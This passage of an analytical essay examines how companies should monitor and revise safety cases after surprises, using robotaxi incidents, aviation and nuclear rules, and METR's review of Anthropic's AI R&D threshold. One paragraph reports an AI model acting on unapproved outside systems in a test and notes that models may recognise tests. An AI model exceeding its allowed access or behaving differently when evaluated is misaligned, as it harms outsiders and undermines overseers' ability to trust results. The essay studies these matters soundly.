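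*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) examines a case similar to the freeway company's, a system that helps cars drive through construction zones. Experts rated how far they accepted each low-level claim and how much information they had, and the researchers converted these ratings into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The claim that the car first detects an object early enough to avoid a collision scored 0.3 for belief, 0.3 for disbelief and 0.4 for uncertainty. The researchers looked more closely at every low-level claim with an uncertainty above 0.2, tried to answer the doubts with evidence, and assigned SPIs where only data from the road could resolve them.

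The method produced four SPIs. The most interesting is how often the car starts an emergency manoeuvre without having identified the kind of situation it is in, because this could reveal situations the engineers left out. However, the thresholds don't have numbers yet, and the researchers leave collecting road data to future work. Their calculation also gives a belief of only 0.02 in the top claim, largely because it multiplies the beliefs in the claims below. The ratings may help engineers decide where to put monitors, but 0.02 is not a useful estimate of how safe the car is.

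Herd and Heinemann tested their cone-detection indicator only in a simulator. Outside driving, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which deals with robots that work alongside people, says that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". Airlines and other aviation operators have used SPIs in service for years as part of their safety management systems, but the Flight Safety Foundation found through a survey and workshops that organisations define, interpret and use them very differently. Aviation's experience shows that organisations can use such indicators routinely, but gives less evidence about whether a breach would make them revise a safety argument.

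According to Laxman and colleagues, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed a "Dynamic Safety Case Management System" for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models. These models could well need one, because developers retrain them and connect them to new tools, and users put them to uses that nobody tested.

In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the testers relied on the model's training to keep it from harming outsiders. To monitor that assumption, they could have counted runs in which the model acted on any system outside an approved list, and halted the test automatically if the count rose above zero. The model affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs. If the runs had taken place one at a time in random order, the halt would have had a 93% chance of stopping the test within ten runs. The halt would still have come after the model's first action on an unapproved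 system, unless the software also blocked unapproved connections.

Test-based indicators can also look good only because the model recognised the test. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles too: too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. Developers and reviewers would also have to agree on which sources of live data to trust.

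### Assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to monitoring assumptions is that engineers can attach an indicator only to an assumption somebody has noticed. Dewar warns that when a plan works, the assumptions behind it get buried in the organisation's routines until nobody remembers making them.

Indicators on high-level claims can catch some problems that monitoring individual assumptions would miss. A count of cars in closed lanes includes every incursion, whether the cause was a gap in the cones, a software update or something nobody had imagined. The warning comes only after a car has entered a closed lane, but that can still be before anyone is hurt. The count mustn't rely on the car's own detection of closures, because a car that fails to detect a closure won't report an incursion. The company could instead compare the cars' recorded positions with the road agency's closure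 records.

People outside the company can fill some of the remaining gaps because they don't share its assumptions. Examples include the counts kept by San Francisco's fire department and Austin's school district. Such reports are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but not for estimating rates, because people report more when a problem is in the news. Outsiders can also help before launch. Dewar suggests showing them the list of assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add one they find obvious.

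A company can also track what share of incidents are of a new kind. In the earlier example, the expected share was about 37.5%. If eight of the next ten incidents are new, which would happen less than 1% of the time at that rate, the roads or the software have probably changed in a way the safety case doesn't cover. Because the estimate is rough, this result is a reason to investigate, not proof. It also doesn't show which assumption is missing.

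None of these measures guarantees a warning before the first serious accident of a new kind. When an accident comes without warning, Leveson would have the company add the missing indicator and find out why it was missing. For example, the freeway company may have had no indicator for passengers stepping out into a closed lane because its hazard analysis covered only people outside the car. In that case, it has probably missed other assumptions about passengers too.

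## Whether one surprise is enough to withdraw the claim of safety

A company that finds a false assumption in its safety case may have to take the system out of service until it has repaired the argument. The reasoning would go like this:

- The company was justified in running driverless cars because it had a sound safety case.
- The safety case is sound only if its assumptions are true.
- The surprise shows that one of them is false.
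- The company therefore has no justification for running the cars until it repairs the safety case.

The conclusion follows only if the safety case was the company's sole justification, and a company could dispute that, along with every other step.

### A good record as a separate justification

A company might reply that its cars have proved safe on the road, even if its original safety case was flawed. Waymo has the best evidence for this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This compares about three crashes with an expected 58 or so for human drivers. These counts are small, but chance can't explain so large a gap. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

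Waymo takes its own crash counts from the reports that NHTSA requires, and calculates crash rates for human drivers from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, it raises the human rate for all injuries, but not for serious injuries. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside or outside the car.

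Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a similar comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body American insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below human drivers' rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

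Empty robotaxis probably explain little of Waymo's lower injury rate. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, so there is often nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates in any of the vehicles, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

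Another objection is that a new robotaxi has better safety equipment than the average car, a point Koopman and Widen (2024) make about such comparisons in general in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Waymo cites insurance research that found 90% fewer injury claims for its cars than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, so equipment can't account for much of the difference either.

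The choice of human drivers for comparison matters too. A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire cars and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says that finding is wrong. Waymo says there are no public data for a fair comparison with professional drivers.

Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its cars are safer than average human drivers on ordinary city streets. But both comparisons exclude freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026, so they provide no direct evidence about that danger.

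Even if Waymo's crash record included freeways, a danger to road workers might not be visible in the overall figures. Those figures imply about 183 crashes with an injury, against about 1,024 for human drivers. Ten more crashes, each injuring a road worker, would lower the reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 81%. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, so there is no sign that it has made passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians in general, but it has no separate figure for road workers.

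Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such concentrations "risk hot spots" and lists driving into closed construction areas as an example. He imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would call those cars acceptably safe. Koopman would set a separate threshold for each requirement, so that a company can't offset the danger to one group with a very good average. Applied rigidly, separate thresholds could rule out a system that saves thousands of lives, but in practice a company can often remove the hot spot and keep most of the benefit.

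A record also predicts future safety less reliably if the cars or their surroundings change. Waymo's school-bus defect came from a software release, so miles driven before that release could not have revealed it. Results also differ between cities. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks that process afterwards against its crash figures.

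### Margins and backups

A safety case can contain a false assumption and still have a true top claim. Suppose the invented freeway company claimed at most one incursion into a closed lane per million miles, and its analysis predicted one per 10 million. If a false assumption makes the true rate three times the predicted one, the claim is still true, because the true rate is only 0.3 per million miles.

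A backup can have the same effect, but only if the company didn't already need it to reach its target. Suppose the company's map misses one closure in 100, and the car itself fails to recognise one in 100. If the failures are independent, both will miss one closure in 10,000. If the map turns out to be useless, the car will still miss one in 100. The claim still holds if the company promised to miss no more than one in 50, but not if it promised one in 5,000. Engineers often add a second safeguard because the first isn't good enough alone. In that case, losing either one makes the claim false, even if the cars then drive for months without an incident.

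The backup also mustn't depend on the assumption that failed. Three of the freeway company's four protections relied on the car recognising the closure, so they couldn't back each other up when it didn't.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) requires a safety argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the people who made it considered what could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. Even by this standard, a surprise that falls within a known margin doesn't undermine the claim of safety, because the assessment stays the same. But until the company shows that the margin covers the surprise, it has no good reason to make the top claim, even though the claim may be true. Checking the margin may take an hour if it was already in the safety case. If engineers find it only after the surprise, an outsider should check that they didn't invent it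 to rescue the claim.

### Chance and misread events

A few failures may be bad luck if the claim is about a rate, and whatever the claim, somebody may have misread the event.

Raw incident reports need a lot of checking. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash reports, which described only 977 incidents because companies filed updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. They then excluded about a quarter of the incidents. In 107 the automation wasn't engaged, 88 didn't happen on a public road, and 76 weren't really crashes, such as when a parking gate's arm hit a car. Some incidents fell into more than one group.

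A report of a car in a closed lane could be just as misleading. An employee may have been driving, or the crew may have reopened the lane before the road agency updated its schedule. Checking the car's logs and calling the crew could probably establish within a few days whether either was the case.

The company still has to decide whether to restrict the cars in the meantime. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the incursion was real, it should weigh 30% of the harm it would expect from a real defect against the full disruption a restriction would cause. Keeping the cars off freeways for three days causes little disruption, so the company doesn't have to be sure the safety claim is false before it acts.

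A breached safety performance indicator may also mean that engineers set its threshold badly. Marvin Loba and colleagues, in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, expect this early in commercial service, and would sometimes recalibrate the threshold instead of changing the safety argument. That is reasonable, but a company could use recalibration to dismiss any surprise, so it should be able to explain why the old threshold was wrong without citing the breach.

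### What withdrawal would cost

Even if the incursion was real, no margin covers it, and the claim is false, the company should not necessarily take every car off the road, because its passengers would then travel some other way.

When its fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a 60-day shutdown would lead to seven or eight more such crashes. The real number would probably be lower, because passengers who drove themselves wouldn't replace the miles Waymo's cars drive empty, and some passengers would take public transport, which is safer than a car.

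The figures in this example are invented. A company's cars drive 4 million miles a week, a tenth of them on freeways. They have 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.20 for the human drivers who would replace them. The company then discovers that its cars enter a closed lane once per 400,000 freeway miles, and guesses that one in ten of these entries would seriously injure a road worker. The repair will take eight weeks.

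| Choice for the eight weeks | Expected ordinary serious crashes | Expected serious injuries to road workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving everywhere | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| Leave the freeways | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Withdraw every car | 6.40 | 0 | 6.40 |

Withdrawing every car is by far the worst choice. Leaving the freeways is slightly better than carrying on, but if only one incursion in 20 injures a worker, the total for carrying on falls to 1.04, which makes it better than leaving the freeways. The real injury rate is unknown. None of the 24 closed-lane incursions that Waymo reported in the spring and autumn of 2026 injured anyone. If the incursions were independent, this would rule out only injury rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence.

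When the totals are this close, it matters who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but road workers have no say in whether one drives into their closed lane. That is a good reason for the company to take its cars off the freeways even if it expects no fewer injuries overall.

Cruise couldn't use such a partial restriction, because its cars could have driven off on any street with someone underneath. It was therefore reasonable to pause the whole driverless fleet. A company also needs a safety record before it can claim that withdrawing its cars would lead to more deaths. According to IIHS, Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash.

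Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who finds it odd that companies keep testing self-driving cars after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. But drug trial monitors compare deaths among patients who did and didn't receive the drug, and they may end a trial early because the drug works so well that everyone should have it. The analogy with drug trials is more useful as an argument for monitors who are independent of the company and decide beforehand what would make them stop the testing.

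A company that keeps operating after a failure can also lose public trust. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes, although Cruise's dealings with regulators and its costs also contributed to its shutdown. A few weeks off the freeways is a small loss if it prevents an injury that could end a service that is safer overall.

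Loba and colleagues seem to take a stricter view, writing that "at no point should there be an invalid argumentation post-deployment". No company can be sure of meeting this requirement if it is taken literally, because an assumption may have been false since launch without anyone knowing. It makes more sense as a rule that, after a surprise, the company should operate only where it still has a valid argument. Loba and colleagues mention narrowing the operational design domain as a possible response. By leaving the freeways, the company gives up the uses that depended on the false assumption and can rely on its argument for city streets the same day.

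This works only if the argument for city streets holds without the rest of the safety case. The company could prepare for surprises by writing a reduced safety case for each use it might have to give up, such as freeways, night driving or rain. One surprise could then justify withdrawing a claim without taking the whole fleet off the road.

### Leveson's criticism and the Nimrod

All these replies leave a company room to argue, and the people arguing often wrote the safety case and believe it. Nancy Leveson, who criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), thinks the problem starts with asking people to argue that a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people making such an argument tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook or explain away the rest. Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020) reports a talk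 in which Leveson said that anyone using hazard analysis to prove a system safe is "using it wrong". She would use it to produce safety requirements during design.

In a mailing-list discussion headed "NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits", Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids this bias because the company doesn't choose what to show the regulator. That is partly right, since a company can't easily leave out a compulsory test that its car has failed. But people can carry out a required process with the conclusion already in mind. Boeing followed the rules when it rated the hazard of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, but the rating was wrong.

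Leveson's 2011 paper also said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore oil was already dangerous and Britain introduced safety cases there in response to a disaster.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft is better evidence for her criticism. It caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people responsible for its safety case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case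 "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Long service, like Waymo's mileage, is weaker evidence of safety once the machine changes. The Nimrod's fire probably began when fuel escaped during in-flight refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had flown for years before the RAF equipped it for in-flight refuelling, so those years provided no evidence about this danger.

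Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible, but reject the idea that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Loba and colleagues find that producing them late is widespread in the car industry, and warn that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around the evidence they already have. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without the bias.

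If these critics are right, engineers should give a surprise more weight than another clean test result, because a surprise is one of the few pieces of evidence that the people who wrote the safety case didn't choose.

### Defeaters and independent review

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to counter the bias by making doubt part of the safety case. Under their approach, Assurance 2.0, the safety case's writers look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. They record each defeater in the argument, next to the claim it challenges. They then refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a remaining doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable.

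For the freeway company's claim that its cars stay out of closed lanes, one defeater would be "a crew may leave a gap in the cones". Anyone who wrote this down would soon have noticed that none of the 300 staged work zones contained a gap. Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to ask how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. For a test, one can measure this with the ratio

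P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

If the claim is false because cars drive through gaps, they will still pass nearly every test without a gap. Each such pass is almost as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so 300 of them do almost nothing to answer the defeater. If every test instead includes a gap, a defective car might pass 30% of the time and a sound one every time. Each pass would then be about 3.3 times as likely if the claim is true, and five independent passes in a row would be about 400 times as likely.

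Looking for defeaters also helps after a surprise. Either nobody had listed the defeater behind the surprise, or somebody had listed it but wrongly dismissed it. A wrong dismissal is a reason to recheck every other defeater that the same people dismissed on similar grounds.

The weakness of this approach is that authors can list only the doubts they know how to answer, so safety cases also need reviewers who want to find faults. A contributor to the same *NYTimes* mailing-list discussion suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review.

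*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes systematic methods for evaluating safety cases as underdeveloped. It presents one such method and reports using it on several developers' safety cases. Part of the method is to compare a company's argument with safety cases that experts have reviewed, including one based on a framework that Wagner helped to write. This should expose topics the company has left out, but it could easily miss an assumption that the reviewed safety cases share.

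Hiring an independent reviewer isn't enough either. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for failing to check the work properly. A company could test its reviewers by planting 20 errors in a draft, such as a test report for the wrong software version or a backup that depends on the safeguard it is meant to replace. If the reviewers find only six, they have probably missed most of the real errors too.

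## Who must revise the argument, and what the law requires

A developer can reopen its own safety argument at any time. An outside assessor can dispute a claim but usually can't make the developer act. A regulator with the right powers can stop the system from operating until the developer answers its objections.

The developer knows the most, because it has the logs, the software and the minutes of meetings where it rejected proposed safeguards. It also pays for stopping. For example, the invented company's cars drive 400,000 freeway miles a week and would injure an expected 0.8 road workers if they kept driving during an eight-week repair. If leaving the freeways costs the company $2 for every mile not driven, stopping for the repair costs $6.4 million. If each serious injury costs it $2 million in compensation, continuing to drive costs an expected $1.6 million, so a company that considered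 only money would keep driving.

The threat of regulatory action can reverse that. Suppose that if anyone is injured, there is a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will suspend the whole fleet, at a cost of $100 million. The chance of at least one injury in eight weeks is about 55%, so the threat adds about $5.5 million to the expected cost of carrying on, which makes leaving the freeways slightly cheaper.

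Regulators can be too cautious, because the public blames them for accidents they allowed and rarely thanks them for letting a service continue. They also depend on the developer for data, and may be slow to admit that they approved something unsafe. An assessor has less at stake in the system, but the developer often pays the assessor and decides whether to hire the firm again.

### American recalls and the Tesla query

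American vehicle-safety law contains little about safety arguments. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must tell the regulator, NHTSA, generally within five working days, then notify owners and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall after its own investigation. The manufacturer's report describes the defect, how it was found and the remedy. It doesn't have to name the assumption that failed or list what else depended on it, so outsiders can only infer the safety argument behind Waymo's recalls.

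NHTSA also doesn't normally have a safety case to compare with the defect. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, federal safety self-assessments for automated vehicles are voluntary, NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and manufacturers have tended to submit high-level descriptions.

NHTSA can, however, investigate whether a remedy worked, through what is called a recall query. Its best-known query concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update with more prominent alerts, further checks when a driver switched the steering feature on, and a suspension for drivers who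 repeatedly ignored warnings.

NHTSA opened its query in April 2024 because it was concerned about crashes in updated cars and the results of its own tests of the remedy. It soon listed 20 such crashes. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Eighteen months after opening the query, NHTSA still hadn't announced a conclusion.

In safety-case terms, the failed assumption was that drivers would keep watching the road. The update was meant to make them do so more often, but the system still depended on their attention. Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because a remedy that halved the crash rate in such a large fleet would still leave many crashes. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the distance driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update, and some measure of how attentive the drivers were. If Tesla had been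 required to revise the safety argument, it would have had to state what the new alerts were supposed to achieve, and NHTSA could then have checked the results against that claim.

### California's freeway order

California comes closer to regulating the argument itself. The state adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the rules for commercial service, requires permit applicants to submit a comprehensive description of a safety case covering the safety of the vehicle's functions, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operation. The DMV can have outside experts review it. Inside Global Tech reports that the DMV rejected an objection from some commenters that California's idea of a safety case goes further than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600.

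California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the system's life. The DMV even removed the word "completed" from the definition. But the deployment rules name only seven changes for which a company has to apply for an amended permit and submit an updated safety case:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
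- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a condition that limits operation
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of service

The list includes neither accidents nor software releases, so the update that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses would not have required an amendment. Permits for commercial service also don't expire, so there is no renewal at which the DMV would automatically see the argument again. The rules require companies to submit the safety case with applications, so a company that already had a permit might not have to submit one until it next applied for a change.

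The DMV has strong powers after an incident. It can demand information about what happened, including the software version and the measures taken, and can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists targeted restrictions on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the DMV's enforcement tools. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits outright in 2023, but in November 2026 it only barred Waymo from freeways.

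KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the DMV's stated reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. A spokesperson stressed that the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents. The attempt to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break also contributed to the decision. The DMV was therefore objecting to a failed remedy as well as to dangerous driving, and it did not need to establish which assumption was false.

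The order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo chose on its own to withdraw from freeways in other states, and told Paoletto that it did so to "evaluate our performance" (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

To return, Waymo has to show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline, and the published conditions include no reliability threshold. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 100, Waymo would need 299 independent closures without a failure, or 2,995 for fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo's supervised freeway tests can supply some of this evidence, but whenever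 the specialist behind the wheel takes over near a closure, engineers have to work out from the recording whether the car would have entered it.

The rules require less of a robotaxi company returning to a road than of one starting to operate there. To add freeways to its permit for the first time, a company generally needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. To have a restriction lifted, it must submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiencies, and satisfy the DMV. The DMV could insist on a revised safety argument, but the rules don't oblige it to. This seems backwards, since a failure in service is better evidence against the old argument than a plan to enter a new city.

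Another rule could discourage companies from admitting a defect. The DMV may immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system, and a company must send the DMV its recall report on the day it files the report. A company that recalls its cars promptly therefore risks having them suspended, although the DMV could choose to suspend vehicles only when a recall has no working interim remedy.

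### UN, EU and British rules

In most countries outside North America, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it sells a vehicle. The authority accepts some evidence of safety when it gives that approval, and later reports can show that it should not have accepted that evidence.

| Rules | Status | Monitoring in service | Updating the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026, for a vote by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in June | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports both serious events and regular performance data | The manufacturer keeps a safety case and revises it in the light of experience |
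| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | The manufacturer reports serious occurrences and sends periodic reports | The manufacturer manages safety throughout the vehicle's life, and takes changes that affect the approval back to the authority |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 | The government has to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a yearly report | Vehicles have to keep meeting the Act's safety test; detailed regulations will settle what companies must submit |

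The UN draft connects monitoring to the safety case most directly. But a company could report every incident on time and leave a false assumption in its argument, unless the authority asks to see which claims the incidents affect. National authorities, not the World Forum, approve vehicles, and they will probably differ in how closely they read a revised safety case.

Britain's Act is unusual in requiring a vehicle to drive both safely and legally. The government has to set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act defines driving legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so a company whose cars rarely crash but repeatedly enter closed lanes could still fail the test. The government can then vary, suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate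 incidents without assigning blame, which should make it easier for a company's engineers to talk about the assumptions they relied on.

### Scheduled reviews in nuclear power and offshore oil

Older industries review their safety cases on a schedule, whether or not there has been an incident. British nuclear operators must do so periodically, normally every ten years, and compare the plant with modern standards as well as its original design. The operator of a British offshore installation must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator directs. It must also revise the safety case when circumstances change, and the regulator must accept any material change.

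A scheduled review can find an assumption that has become false without causing an accident, such as one about how fast a pipe corrodes or how many people live nearby. It also gives engineers time and a reason to reread parts of the argument that no one has questioned. But scheduled reviews are infrequent. If an assumption fails at a random moment in a ten-year cycle, the next review is five years away on average. A robotaxi company that releases software every month would make 60 releases between reviews held five years apart.

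Reviews triggered by events are faster, but they focus on whatever has just gone wrong. Someone else's failure can also trigger a review. After the tsunami at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, European regulators had nuclear operators re-examine how their plants would cope with extreme floods, earthquakes and the loss of power and cooling. Some of those plants' safety arguments could have relied on assumptions similar to Fukushima's about how bad a natural disaster might be.

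Robotaxis need both kinds of review, but on different schedules from a reactor's. A company could recheck the assumptions affected by each software release and review the whole argument once a year. California already requires companies to renew testing permits every two years. A similar requirement for commercial service would give the DMV a set date to ask what the company had learned, even after an uneventful year.

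### Pilot response after the 737 MAX

Congress changed American aviation law after the two 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots didn't respond as quickly or correctly as Boeing had assumed. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, the FAA must require a system safety assessment for each significant design change. The assessment must cover how a single failure affects the whole aeroplane and use realistic pilot response times.

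Other parts of the Act address how Boeing's assumption went unchallenged. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can operate important controls without a crew command. Evaluations of how pilots handle a new aeroplane must include pilots from the airlines expected to fly it, because a manufacturer's test pilots may respond better than the average crew. Congress also asked for an outside review of the method the FAA uses to estimate the risk of leaving a defect unrepaired. The FAA had used this method on the MAX after the first crash.

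The Act leaves the FAA to decide what counts as "realistic", including how many seconds to allow and whether an assessment should use the average pilot or the slowest one in 20. These choices can determine whether a hazard is classified as major or catastrophic. The assessment requirement applies to proposed designs and changes, so it doesn't by itself reopen the assessments of airliners already in service. The NTSB had wanted manufacturers to review those as well.

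Still, this is a rare case of a legislature correcting an assumption rather than a component. A rule that only required a second sensor would have fixed the MAX, but the next manufacturer could still have expected too much of its pilots.

### METR's dispute with Anthropic

Developers of general-purpose AI models face fewer binding duties. The closest thing to a legal requirement to revise a safety argument is probably in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe something has materially undermined their grounds for accepting the risk. Signing is voluntary, although the EU law behind the code is binding. Otherwise, outsiders mostly rely on what developers choose to publish and the access they grant.

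METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has twice disputed parts of Anthropic's published risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review. METR has no legal powers, but it had apparently persuaded Anthropic to revise its argument.

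The second dispute concerned an early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets two conditions for reaching it. The company must observe or expect overall progress in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to, say, more computing power.

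In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

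An estimate of 1.97 doesn't show whether the true figure is above two. If the error were symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the company had already crossed the threshold. That margin of error is invented, but almost any realistic one gives a similar answer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because an early warning should come before anyone is certain.

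METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. The disagreement was therefore about a warning indicator and did not affect the top claim that catastrophic risk was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

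Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since spreading the methods could increase the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But the public then has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

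Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, its amended prospectus said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment on 10 November said that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the safety document for Anthropic's newest model, dated 9 November, said that the company didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the amendment is about where the research is heading and the safety document is about a single model.

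The timing suggests that METR's review mattered, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic had been moving towards the new position before METR published, and METR had been working inside the company for some time. Securities law may also have influenced the change, because a company can be liable to investors for a misleading prospectus. Anthropic did not concede that its August statement was wrong. Its determination rested on expectations in November, so it remains in dispute whether its models had already crossed the threshold in July.
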